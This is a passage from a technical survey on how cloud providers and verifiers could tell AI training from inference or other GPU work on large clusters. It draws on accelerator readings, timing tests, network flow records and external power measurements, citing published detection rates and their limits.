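Other researchers have tried more detailed readings. Every accelerator runs a job as a long series of small programs called kernels, and NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can record what happens inside each one, including how many bytes it loads from memory. Xu and colleagues use these records in a method called Wave. The code and data for their 2026 paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, show that the method checks whether a model answering users is as large or as small as its operator claims, which is a different question from the one about training.

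The method works because the size of a network determines how much data its matrix multiplications must load and how many operations they need. The software tests an operator's claim about the model by searching for a network that fits the measurements but contradicts the claim. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests covered versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer cards and an H100.

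The method could be used to catch a company that charges for a large model but secretly runs a cheaper one. It could also help enforce a treaty that allows inference only on approved models, because it might detect an unapproved model of a different size. It would not show whether the same chips were training a model an hour later.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87% to 93% accurate and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a calculation that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. Taking their own nine readings has no noticeable effect on speed. They rightly add that the two classifiers' accuracy figures are not comparable, because the classifiers perform different tasks.

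A slowdown like that rules out continuous monitoring of a commercial service, but a spot check might still be possible. In the tests of minimum model size, sept-usc needed measurements from only two generated tokens, so even a very slow check would finish quickly. The provider would need the customer's cooperation, though, if the customer controlled the server's software or used NVIDIA's confidential mode, which turns off the performance counters.

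### Timing a machine that nobody trusts

All the methods described so far fail if the cluster's owner can forge the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurement that doesn't require the verifier to trust the server or the GPU. The verifier gives the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and times the response. A GPU that is busy with other work should take longer to answer.

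They tried three calculations that compete with other jobs for different parts of the chip:

- **A random search.** The GPU makes guesses until one meets a set condition, as in cryptocurrency mining. This occupies memory and the general-purpose processing units. Luck affects the time even on an idle chip, so the verifier needs many attempts.
- **A chain of calculations.** Each step needs the result of the one before, which makes the time much more predictable.
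- **Large matrix multiplications.** These use the tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI models.

A fourth test measures memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable times, sends queries that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer comes late.

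Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside language models on two GPUs, an older T4 and an H100. On the T4, a model with 7 billion weights slowed the random search more than one with 1.1 billion. On the H100, larger models caused longer delays in the matrix test. The clearest result came from the memory test, in which the researchers filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with data. Answers took more than a third of a second longer when the data was in the server's memory instead. A model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the remaining space and pushed some of the data out, causing a detectable delay.

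Each test has drawbacks for honest users. The three calculations have to run continuously, which uses extra electricity, takes up memory and noticeably slows the customer's own model. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed over ten minutes, but it reserved three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip. Few customers would pay for an H100 if they could use only 20 gigabytes of its memory.

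That restriction might be acceptable under a treaty that required chips to stay idle or run only small jobs. Even then, it would work better for one chip than for a cluster. With 20 gigabytes left on each of 4,000 chips, the company would still have 80 terabytes in total, so the test would make training a large model slower and more awkward but might not prevent it.

The results are more preliminary than those from ordinary readings. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for deciding when an answer is too slow, so they could not report detection or false-alarm rates. They also propose using tiny rounding differences to check which model of GPU did the calculation, but this would not identify the individual chip.

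Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training. The published experiments do not show that it detects training, because the competing jobs were language models running inference. A delay shows that something is using the chip or its memory, which could be either training or inference. The tests would be most useful for checking a claim that chips are idle, because the verifier would only need to detect a substantial job, not classify it.

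## Traffic between machines

A job on 4,000 chips also generates traffic on the network that connects them. The provider usually owns the switches, so it can record this traffic even in a bare-metal rental. The traffic between machines depends on how the customer has divided the work among them.

### What training sends

The four main ways to divide a large training run are data, pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism, and developers usually combine several. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains what chips send under the first three. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of a layer's many parts, called experts.

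| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips send | Where the traffic goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each copy of the model processes different data | Gradients, in large volumes at the end of every step | Between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each group of chips holds some of the layers | Intermediate results forwards and gradients backwards, in small transfers of equal size | Between servers |
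| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share the multiplications in each layer | Partial results, in very large volumes | Usually inside one server |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different experts | Each token's intermediate results, to the chips with the chosen experts and back | Inside and between servers |

With these methods, each chip communicates with the same few partners for the whole run. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 512-GPU job in which each GPU's network card exchanges data with only nine others.

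Suppose the company with 4,000 H100s is secretly training a model with 70 billion weights. It runs 125 copies of the model, each on 32 chips in four servers. There is one gradient per weight, and a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so each copy produces 140 gigabytes of gradients at every step. A common way to pool them is a ring all-reduce:

1. Each copy divides its gradients into 125 pieces. It passes one piece to the next copy in the ring, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After 124 rounds, each copy has the final total for one piece.
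2. The copies pass these totals round the ring for another 124 rounds, until every copy has all of them.

Each copy sends nearly 140 gigabytes in each stage, or about 280 gigabytes per step, and all the copies together send about 35 terabytes. With four million tokens per step and 34% utilisation, a step takes about 1.25 seconds, so each server sends an average of 56 gigabytes per second.

A chatbot's text is a tiny amount of data by comparison. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for one day, handled by an average of 227 servers with eight GPUs each. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 36 megabytes of text per second in total, or 160 kilobytes per second for each server. A server in the training example sends about 350,000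 times as much.

### What simulations send

A physical simulation also alternates between computing and communicating. In a weather forecast, each machine calculates how the air moves in one block of the atmosphere, then exchanges values at the block's surface with the machines handling the neighbouring blocks. If the block is a cube 1,000 cells wide, it has a billion cells, but only about six million are on the surface. The machine therefore sends under 1% of its data at each step, and only to its neighbours.

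Repeating bursts of traffic are therefore not enough to identify training. The volume of traffic and which machines exchange it may help, but some simulations communicate much more than a weather model. For instance, a Fourier transform spread over many machines requires each machine to send data to all the others, which looks more like expert parallelism. Rendering and cryptocurrency mining are easier to recognise because machines can work on separate frames or guesses with very little communication.

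### Serving a model across many machines

The comparison between training and chatbot text is partly misleading because it sets traffic inside the cluster (56 gigabytes per second) against traffic between a chatbot and its users (160 kilobytes). Serving a model that fits on one server needs little traffic between servers, but many companies now spread a large model over several.

Fast networking was already a poor way to tell training from inference in 2024. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam et al., 2024) describes a cluster whose servers had fast connections for training but moved constantly between training and inference as demand changed. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that designers of systems for serving mixture-of-experts models should focus on faster connections between chips.

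One source of internal traffic is the cache that a model creates when it reads a prompt. Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache across the network. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this arrangement the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. In the paper's example, each transfer is about 256 megabytes.

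The volume varies widely with the model's design. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast different models produce this cache on a server with eight H200 GPUs. With 32,000-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits per second. A 512-GPU cluster processing such prompts would have to send 3,800 gigabits per second. With Ring-2.5-1T, a larger model designed to keep its cache small, the same cluster would send only about 170 gigabits per second.

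Expert parallelism can produce even more traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) describes serving DeepSeek-V3 with SGLang, a free program for running language models. The test of answer generation spread the experts over 72 GPUs in nine servers, and each server produced about 22,300 tokens per second.

The model's published dimensions allow a rough estimate of the traffic. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts and sends each token to eight experts in each of them. For each token, an expert receives 7,168 numbers and returns as many. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, this comes to about 10 megabytes per token, or 220 gigabytes per second for each server. The experts are spread evenly over nine servers, so about eight-ninths of this traffic would leave the server, which is more than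 three times the gradient traffic per server in the training example.

A provider therefore cannot recognise training just by measuring how much data crosses the internal network. Traffic during training also depends on the customer's choices, such as batch size. The gradients are 140 gigabytes regardless of how many tokens the model processes in a step, so a batch four times larger would make each step four times longer and cut the average traffic to a quarter.

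The pattern of traffic may be more informative. As *Not All Prefills Are Equal* explains, the cache travels only one way, from the servers that process prompts to those that generate answers. The size of each transfer depends on the length of the prompt, and its timing depends on when users ask questions. In ordinary training, the copies of the model exchange the same volume of gradients at every step, and all of them both send and receive. But expert routing also sends and receives data in regular cycles, in both training and inference. A classifier would have to distinguish the exchange of gradients from this other traffic.

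The same model can also produce very different traffic depending on the customer's priorities. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports running that model on a single server to answer one request as quickly as possible, but spreading its experts over 16 GPUs to serve more people. The first arrangement needs almost no traffic between servers and the second needs a lot.

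Newer hardware could make training and chatbot traffic easier to tell apart again. All the expert traffic in LMSYS's test of answer generation could stay within one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 racks. A training run on 4,000 chips would still have to exchange gradients between dozens of racks. A provider monitoring only the network between racks might then see heavy, regular traffic from training and much less from a chatbot. The difference would shrink if the chatbot sent large caches between racks or used a model too big for one rack.

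### Reconstructing a training job from flow records

Cloud companies already analyse this traffic to find faults, because one faulty connection can slow or stop a training run on thousands of chips. Customers may not want to tell the provider how a job is set up, so Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud have both built systems that work out much of the set-up from the traffic.

Jiang and colleagues' system, LLMPrism, has run on one of Huawei Cloud's training platforms since October 2024. It uses flow records, which are log entries giving the start time, source, destination, size and duration of each transfer, and the switches it passed through. The system then takes three steps:

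1. It groups GPUs that communicated during a short period, such as a minute. Because switches cannot record traffic inside a server, it also merges groups that use exactly the same servers.
2. It classifies each connection within a group as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel. Pipeline transfers within a step tend to be the same size, while data-parallel ones vary.
3. It uses the bursts of data-parallel traffic to find where each training step ends, and builds a timeline for each GPU.

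From one minute of records, the system found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed this count with the customers. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every connection correctly. Jiang and colleagues also compared one timeline with detailed logs from inside a 1,024-GPU job and found an error of no more than 0.3%.

These results are impressive, given that the records contain none of the customer's code or data. However, the test jobs all came from Huawei's internal customers, because privacy rules kept the researchers from checking other customers' jobs. More importantly, the platform is for training, so the system assumes that every job is a training job. The first step would also group machines running a chatbot, since it only checks whether machines communicate. The second step has only two possible answers, and could easily mislabel cache transfers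 of varying sizes as data-parallel training.

Liu and colleagues' system, SkeletonHunter, monitors Alibaba Cloud's training service, which has more than 40,000 GPUs and runs about 2,000 jobs at once. Every second, it records how much data passes through each network card. It measures the rhythm of the traffic bursts and groups cards with similar rhythms, which are likely to have the same role in different copies of the model. Small differences in timing show the order of the pipeline stages.

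The system uses this layout to decide which connections to test. Over six months it found 4,816 network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2% were real (precision), and it caught 99.3% of failures (recall). These figures measure how well it finds faults, not whether it could distinguish training from inference. Liu and colleagues warn that it may misread jobs in which customers are debugging software or using new kinds of parallelism.

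One reading per second is enough on Alibaba's service, where a training step typically takes about 30 seconds. It would be too slow for the 70-billion-weight example, where a step takes 1.25 seconds. Flow records, which give the start time of each transfer, would be more useful there.

No published study has tested whether network traffic can classify workloads for checking compliance with AI rules. Of the two compliance classifiers from 2026, Rahman and Tajdari's uses accelerator readings and Gargiulo and Kulp's uses electrical current. A useful test would need flow records from large training runs, chatbots spread over many servers, and simulations. Large cloud companies are probably the only organisations that have all three kinds of record.

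Even without such a test, LLMPrism's first step could help with compute accounting because it shows how many chips are working together. If the company's 4,000 chips formed 100 groups that never communicated with each other, they could not be training one model in the ordinary way. If they formed a single group, they could be training one model, or running a chatbot whose prompt-processing servers can send caches to any of the servers that generate answers.

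### Traffic to and from the internet

A chatbot has to send answers to its users, so a provider can check whether a customer who claims to run one sends enough data to the internet. This traffic is much larger than the text alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that streaming an answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At DeepSeek's average of 1.9 million output tokens per second, the packaging would total nearly 400 megabytes per second. If the company used its chips as intensively as DeepSeek, it would send more than twice as much.

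If the company sent almost nothing, the provider would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing. The explanation could be innocent. A new chatbot may have few users, some models produce long reasoning that the user never receives, and bulk jobs such as generating synthetic data may keep their results inside the cluster. The provider could narrow the possibilities by asking for the service's logs and comparing them with the traffic.

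Heavy traffic to users is weaker evidence that the customer is not training, because part of the cluster could still be training. DeepSeek says it uses all of its inference servers for the chatbot during the busy daytime hours and moves some to research and training at night. The provider would need to know which machines sent the answers, as well as how much data left the data centre.

The amount of incoming data does not help much either. At 1.25 seconds per step, the training example uses 3.2 million tokens, or about 13 megabytes of text, per second. That is less than the chatbot exchanges with its users, and the company could have uploaded the training text months earlier. The finished model is also small. It is 140 gigabytes, which DeepSeek's chatbot would send in about six minutes.

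Large transfers between data centres can come from inference as well as training. *Prefill-as-a-Service* examines a service in which 32 GPUs in one cluster process long prompts and 64 GPUs in another do the rest of the work. The paper calculates from measurements of each part that the first cluster would send the second an average of 13 gigabits per second. At that rate, the service would take less than 14 hours to exceed the 80-terabyte limit in the earlier example of split jobs. Google DeepMind trained a model across four regions over connections slower than 13 gigabits per second.

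This complicates Scher and Thiergart's proposal to give groups of chips only enough outside bandwidth for text. The limit would prevent companies from splitting a service between sites in this way, but they might still be able to serve large models, because LMSYS's 96-GPU system would fit inside one of the proposed groups of 128 chips.

### What encryption hides

Encryption hides a message's contents, but the network needs a readable address to deliver it. The provider can normally see the addresses, size and time of each transfer, which is nearly everything LLMPrism uses. So although NVIDIA's confidential mode removes many accelerator readings, it should leave flow records largely intact.

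Traffic between users and a data centre is normally encrypted, but the encryption often ends at a gateway inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that traffic beyond this point is often unencrypted, although some operators encrypt internal connections too. An observer who cannot read the contents can see a 256-megabyte transfer but cannot directly confirm whether it is a chatbot's cache or part of a model's gradients.

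An outside verifier could not rely on the owner's flow records and would need its own taps on the cables. Baker and colleagues list these taps as an open research problem, along with a method for checking the captured data against a declared job. They found that such problems had received little or no work by early 2025. The 2026 paper on fingerprinting leaves taps on the internal network to later work.

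Encryption could also help a verifier. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building encrypted connections into the chips so that the hardware can prove which chips are linked and, if the rules require it, limit how many can work together. A verifier could then check that a connected group stays within a size limit without classifying the traffic inside it.

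## Power measured outside the machine

A cluster's owner could falsify accelerator readings and flow records, but electricity use is harder to misreport because every calculation uses power, and a meter clamped around a supply cable can measure it without relying on the owner's software. An outside verifier could own the meter, choose its settings and seal it against tampering. The owner could then change the readings only by changing what the machines do or by altering the electrical equipment between the machines and the meter.

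Cloud providers could use the same kind of meter on their tenants, including those who rent bare-metal servers or turn on NVIDIA's confidential mode.

A power meter produces only one reading at a time, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine from each GPU. A busy chatbot and a training run can both draw a lot of power, so a verifier can learn little from the level of power alone and has to look at how it changes over time.

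### Why training has a rhythm

During the forward and backward passes, a chip's arithmetic units are busy and it draws close to its maximum power. While the chips exchange gradients, those units are mostly idle and the power falls. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the drop is about 560 watts.

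Standard training synchronizes the chips, so their drops in power add up. If the company were secretly training the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section, the power draw of its 4,000 chips could fall by as much as 2.2 megawatts and recover every 1.25 seconds.

Other data centres usually have a much smoother load. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a report from a US government laboratory, explain that an ordinary data centre runs many independent tasks whose rises and falls in power use tend to cancel out. The chips running a chatbot work in cycles, one for each token they generate, but the mix of requests keeps changing, so the cycles have no steady rhythm.

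*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows this rhythm in a power recording from a large production job on H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), so a cycle took between a third of a second and five seconds. Developers try to exchange gradients while the chips are still computing, which shortens the drop in power, but most large jobs still have to pause at the end of each step.

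### A probe on one GPU

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported power measurements taken at the closest practical point, the cables that feed a single GPU. Their probe wraps around the cables and senses the magnetic field of the current. They used it on an NVIDIA H200, taking ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

They ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each in four ways:

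- inference
- full fine-tuning, which updates every weight
- LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning that also appears in Rahman and Tajdari's tests
- gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several small batches before it updates the weights once

They recorded each combination and each of 25 non-AI workloads ten times, for a total of 930 recordings. Like Rahman and Tajdari's, the classifier works in two steps, with a random forest for each. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the current. Most describe the signal's spectrum, meaning how much of its variation comes from slow oscillations and how much from fast ones.

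The classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models that were not in its training data. Because 55% of the recordings were of training workloads, labelling every recording "training" would give 55% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro-F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines a class's precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The high score shows that the classifier also did well on inference and non-AI work.

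The weight update was the most distinctive part of training. Memory speed limits the update, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. The current briefly becomes quieter and its spectrum changes, which does not happen during inference.

The update may be harder to see in a large training run. Each GPU in these tests held a whole model, but the 70-billion-weight example spreads each copy over 32 chips, so each chip holds about 2.2 billion weights. Each chip would finish its share of the update sooner, so the quiet moment would be shorter.

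Almost all of the signal's power was below 20 kilohertz (kHz, or thousands of cycles per second), and the stages of a training step differed most clearly below 200 Hz. A much cheaper instrument would therefore do nearly as well. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%. With twice as many readings, it was 92.1%, so differences of two or three points are probably noise.

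These are strong results for such a short recording, but the test covered a narrow range of work. All the inference jobs processed prompts of a fixed length, and none generated an answer. Processing prompts resembles training more closely than generating answers does, which made the test harder in one way, but the results do not show how the classifier would label a live chatbot. Most of the non-AI workloads were single operations such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying matrices, and none was film rendering or a complete physical simulation. All the training jobs further trained existing models, so the test also did not show whether the probe could distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training.

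*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a follow-up from November, uses newer recordings from the same type of card. They include periods of training inside a declared inference service, which is closer to what a verifier would face.

Using this method on the company's whole cluster would require 4,000 probes, one for each chip, and a verifier would need access to the inside of every server to install them. At two bytes per reading and ten million readings a second, the probes would produce 80 gigabytes of data a second. The lower rate would produce a manageable 300 megabytes or so a second, but someone would still have to guard the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

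### Following the rhythm from a building's meter

One meter on the cable that supplies a rack or a whole building would be far simpler, but it would not capture most of the detail in the GPU probe's recordings. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, explains that a GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change, so a whole facility needs roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp up or down. A meter at the building's supply would miss the fast oscillations but should still detect a rhythm of about one cycle per second.

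Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a way to find this rhythm (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they tested it on simulated ones. They simulated AI training with a model of power demand that Ko and Zhu had designed to study the stability of power grids (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025).

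In the model, each training step has two phases. Power stays near its peak for 55% to 80% of the step, while the chips compute, and then falls by about 30% while they exchange gradients. A run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, and the length of individual steps varies by about 10%.

In the simulated data centre, one large training run uses 90% of the power for AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues simulated an honest data centre in which inference replaces the large run and the small jobs continue. The detector therefore has to distinguish one large run from several small ones, which is useful for rules that allow small-scale training.

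A simple detector would look for a sharp peak at one frequency in the spectrum of the whole recording, but it fails when the rhythm drifts, because the peak spreads over many frequencies and disappears into the background. Real runs speed up and slow down. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so a single faulty part delays the whole run. Overheating or a congested network can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes over a day can shift its speed by another 1% or 2%.

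Kimpson and colleagues solved this problem with a method that researchers have used to follow submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves. It has three steps:

1. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
2. In each frame, it compares the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz with the median for that frame. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the contrast, *L*.
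3. It looks for the path through the chart, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total contrast after a penalty for every change of frequency.

The score of the best path is:

*V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]*

Here *N* is the number of frames, *kⱼ* is the position of the path in frame *j*, and *λ* is the penalty for moving to a neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away. The researchers set *λ* to 1. The Viterbi algorithm finds the maximum over all possible paths without trying them one at a time.

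Suppose a training run's rhythm is ten times as strong as the median. Each frame on the path then adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, to the total. If the rhythm shifts to the next frequency, following it subtracts 1 from the total, but the frame still adds 2.3, so the path follows the shift. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they are brief and scattered, and a path that jumped between them would lose more in penalties than it gained.

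The detector reports training if the score is above about 0.91. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of honest recordings would exceed it. For a path that never changes frequency, the threshold corresponds to power about 2.5 times the median.

They measured drift as the typical distance of the rhythm from its average frequency, and simulated 200 recordings for each amount:

| Drift | Detection rate, tracker | Detection rate, fixed-frequency filter |
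|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | Not stated |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | Not stated |

The comparison matters most at the smaller amounts of drift. If a run with one step per second slows by tens of percent, its rhythm shifts by a few tenths of a hertz, and the fixed filter already misses many runs at that level. These figures are for operators who don't try to hide training. One disguise reduced the tracker's detection rate to 27%.

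At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest data centre would set off the detector about three times a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a single decision based on all of a day's windows, which raised a false alarm in only 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the evidence. Ko and Zhu had not modelled inference, so Kimpson's team built their own version from published descriptions of how chatbots schedule their work. They deliberately made its power fluctuate a lot, but never compared it with measurements from a real service.

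### What the meter has to do

A fairly basic power meter is enough. In the simulations, the tracker needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Both requirements follow from the length of a training step.

Averaging over too long a period removes the rhythm. If a step takes one second and each reading is a one-second average, every reading covers one full high and low phase, so all the readings are the same. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%. It fell to 33% when the meter took only one reading a second, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm correctly.

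By that rule, two readings a second should capture only rhythms up to 1 Hz. The tracker still found faster ones because they showed up in the readings as slower rhythms, as a fast-spinning wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly. Many meters filter out such false rhythms. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range up to 1.7 Hz.

The power readings that data centres already collect are often too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds, so these records would fail both conditions. A chip inside the power supply takes a reading every tenth of a second, which would be fast enough, but the averaging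 removes the rhythm before Meta logs the data.

Utilities already have suitable instruments on their side of the connection. Phasor measurement units, which monitor the state of the grid, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. Chatterjee and colleagues found that they work very well for oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, a range that includes the tracker's rhythm. A data centre's owner has no control over these instruments. But the instruments measure the combined power of everything behind the connection, so in a building with many tenants they could not show whose job was producing the rhythm.

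### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power, whatever causes it. To find out how often other work would trigger a detector, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training:

- inference on requests that arrived at regular intervals
- a non-AI program with a cycle like that of training
- a control circuit that kept raising and lowering the power
- a job that calculated gradients without updating any weights
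- a job that performed every stage of a training step and then discarded the update

They tested three classifiers on these loads. Two combined the tracker's score with other features, and the third was a random forest that used the shape of the power signal. All three labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Better software could not fully solve this problem, because no method that uses only power measurements can distinguish two jobs that draw power in exactly the same way.

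The last two jobs are unlikely to occur in practice, but the first three resemble real workloads. A company that generates synthetic data may send fixed batches of prompts through a model around the clock, and a group of servers that only processes prompts may also work in regular cycles. Large physical simulations have a similar cycle.

Control circuits are a smaller concern on a big cluster. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the researchers measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power management. These rhythms should not be synchronised across cards, so they partly cancel out. With 4,000 cards, the combined swing would be only about 63 times that of one card (the square root of 4,000), while synchronised training would produce a swing 4,000 times that of one card. A verifier could also keep a list of known rhythms from a site's equipment, as gravitational-wave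 researchers do for their instruments.

When the tracker raises an alarm, the verifier therefore has good reason to look more closely but cannot yet conclude that the job is training. A provider could then check its network records. If the company's power draw falls every 1.25 seconds and its servers exchange about 35 terabytes in each cycle, training is a much more likely explanation than bulk inference. Nobody has yet tested power and network data together.

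The tracker also does not directly measure how much computing a job used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, addresses that question.

### Rhythms at real sites

Data centres publish very few measurements that could test these simulations. Ko and Zhu could not find public data from the newest sites. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads and found that research on oscillations from AI workloads relies almost entirely on synthetic power demand or estimates from computing records.

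One of the best public records comes from Dominion Energy, a US utility. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) studies a 100-megawatt data centre on its network. In July 2025, after a nearby line went out of service, the power on another line began to swing by 10 to 15 megawatts. The swings came from the data centre, although they looked like grid instability caused by the outage. Readings from earlier that day showed that the data centre had been producing the same 0.4 Hz rhythm before the outage. The swings appeared on the other line because more of the data centre's power was now flowing through it.

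The researchers then examined about a year of readings, going back to when the site first drew power. In the summer of 2024, its main rhythm was 0.7 Hz, which never returned. The most common rhythm over the whole period was 0.2 Hz. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The 0.2 Hz rhythm drifted continuously in December 2024 but held steady in 2025.

This record supports two of the tracker's assumptions: that a utility can see a data centre's rhythm from outside the building, and that the rhythm can drift. But Mishra and colleagues do not identify the work that caused any of these patterns, so the record cannot show how often a detector would be right.

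The site normally divides its load between two supplies, but in July 2025 it had moved the load from the first to the second, and the first showed no rhythm. A verifier would therefore have to put a meter on every supply.

The most common rhythm at this site, 0.2 Hz, is below the 0.3 to 1.7 Hz range that the tracker searches. The tracker might still have found it, because a cycle that is not perfectly smooth also produces weaker oscillations at multiples of its main frequency, here 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Training with much longer steps would be harder to find. The tracker's range corresponds to steps of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but a step of Megatron-Turing NLG took 44 seconds, and steps on Alibaba's training service typically take about 30. Choukse and colleagues also report that drops in power can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job.

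A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. A 16-second frame is shorter than one full step of a job like Megatron-Turing NLG, so each frame would have to last several minutes and a recording several hours. Recordings of that length are practical when a training run lasts for months, but the published detection rates would not apply, and the rhythm would have more time to drift.

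Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their test with an external meter on a real group of GPUs. A single GPU would not be enough. On one A100 at full load, the training rhythm changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, because the GPU had no others to wait for.

### Smoothing power for the grid

Utilities consider these swings a problem. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can do more harm than a single one if their rhythm matches a natural frequency of the grid or of a generator's shaft, because each one then adds to the oscillation. Choukse and colleagues warn that this could damage turbines.

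Some utilities have begun to limit a facility's power oscillations. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, caps them at 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. The tracker searches only frequencies within the first range. The company with 4,000 chips could cause swings of only about 2.2 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt limit, but a frontier training run could easily exceed it. Data centres therefore have a legitimate reason to remove the signal that a verifier would look for.

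They can do this in several ways:

| Method | Published result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra calculations that fill the pauses, at Microsoft | Could raise power use to the GPU's full rated level | Under 5% of performance, plus wasted energy |
| Extra calculations that fill the pauses, at Meta | Removed the visible pulses from a very large training cluster | Under 3% of performance |
| Minimum power level built into GB200 GPUs | Leaves swings of at least 20% of rated power | 10.5% more energy, in a simulation |
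| Energy storage in the rack, *EasyRider* | Spreads changes that took milliseconds over 30 seconds or more | Extra hardware |

Meta's result is the most worrying for a verifier, because it comes from a working cluster. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a program that keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy whenever the main job leaves them idle, and a single setting turns it on. Their chart of the cluster's power shows no pulses from training once the program is running. But they were checking whether the swings were small enough for the grid. The tracker searches minutes of data for faint rhythms, and might still detect one too faint to see on a chart.

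The GB200's built-in limit would probably leave more for a meter to detect. The GPU can keep its power from falling below 90% of its rated level, but brief peaks still reach 110%. Choukse and colleagues point out that a 100-megawatt job could therefore swing by 20 megawatts, too much for a utility that allowed only 10. That swing should be easy to measure. The tracker also compares each frequency with others in the same recording, so a method that weakened them all equally would have little effect until the signal was as faint as the meter's own noise.

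Removing only the frequencies around the training rhythm would reduce detection more. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, using electrical equipment to remove half of the power swing near those frequencies lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered the rate to between 45% and 63%.

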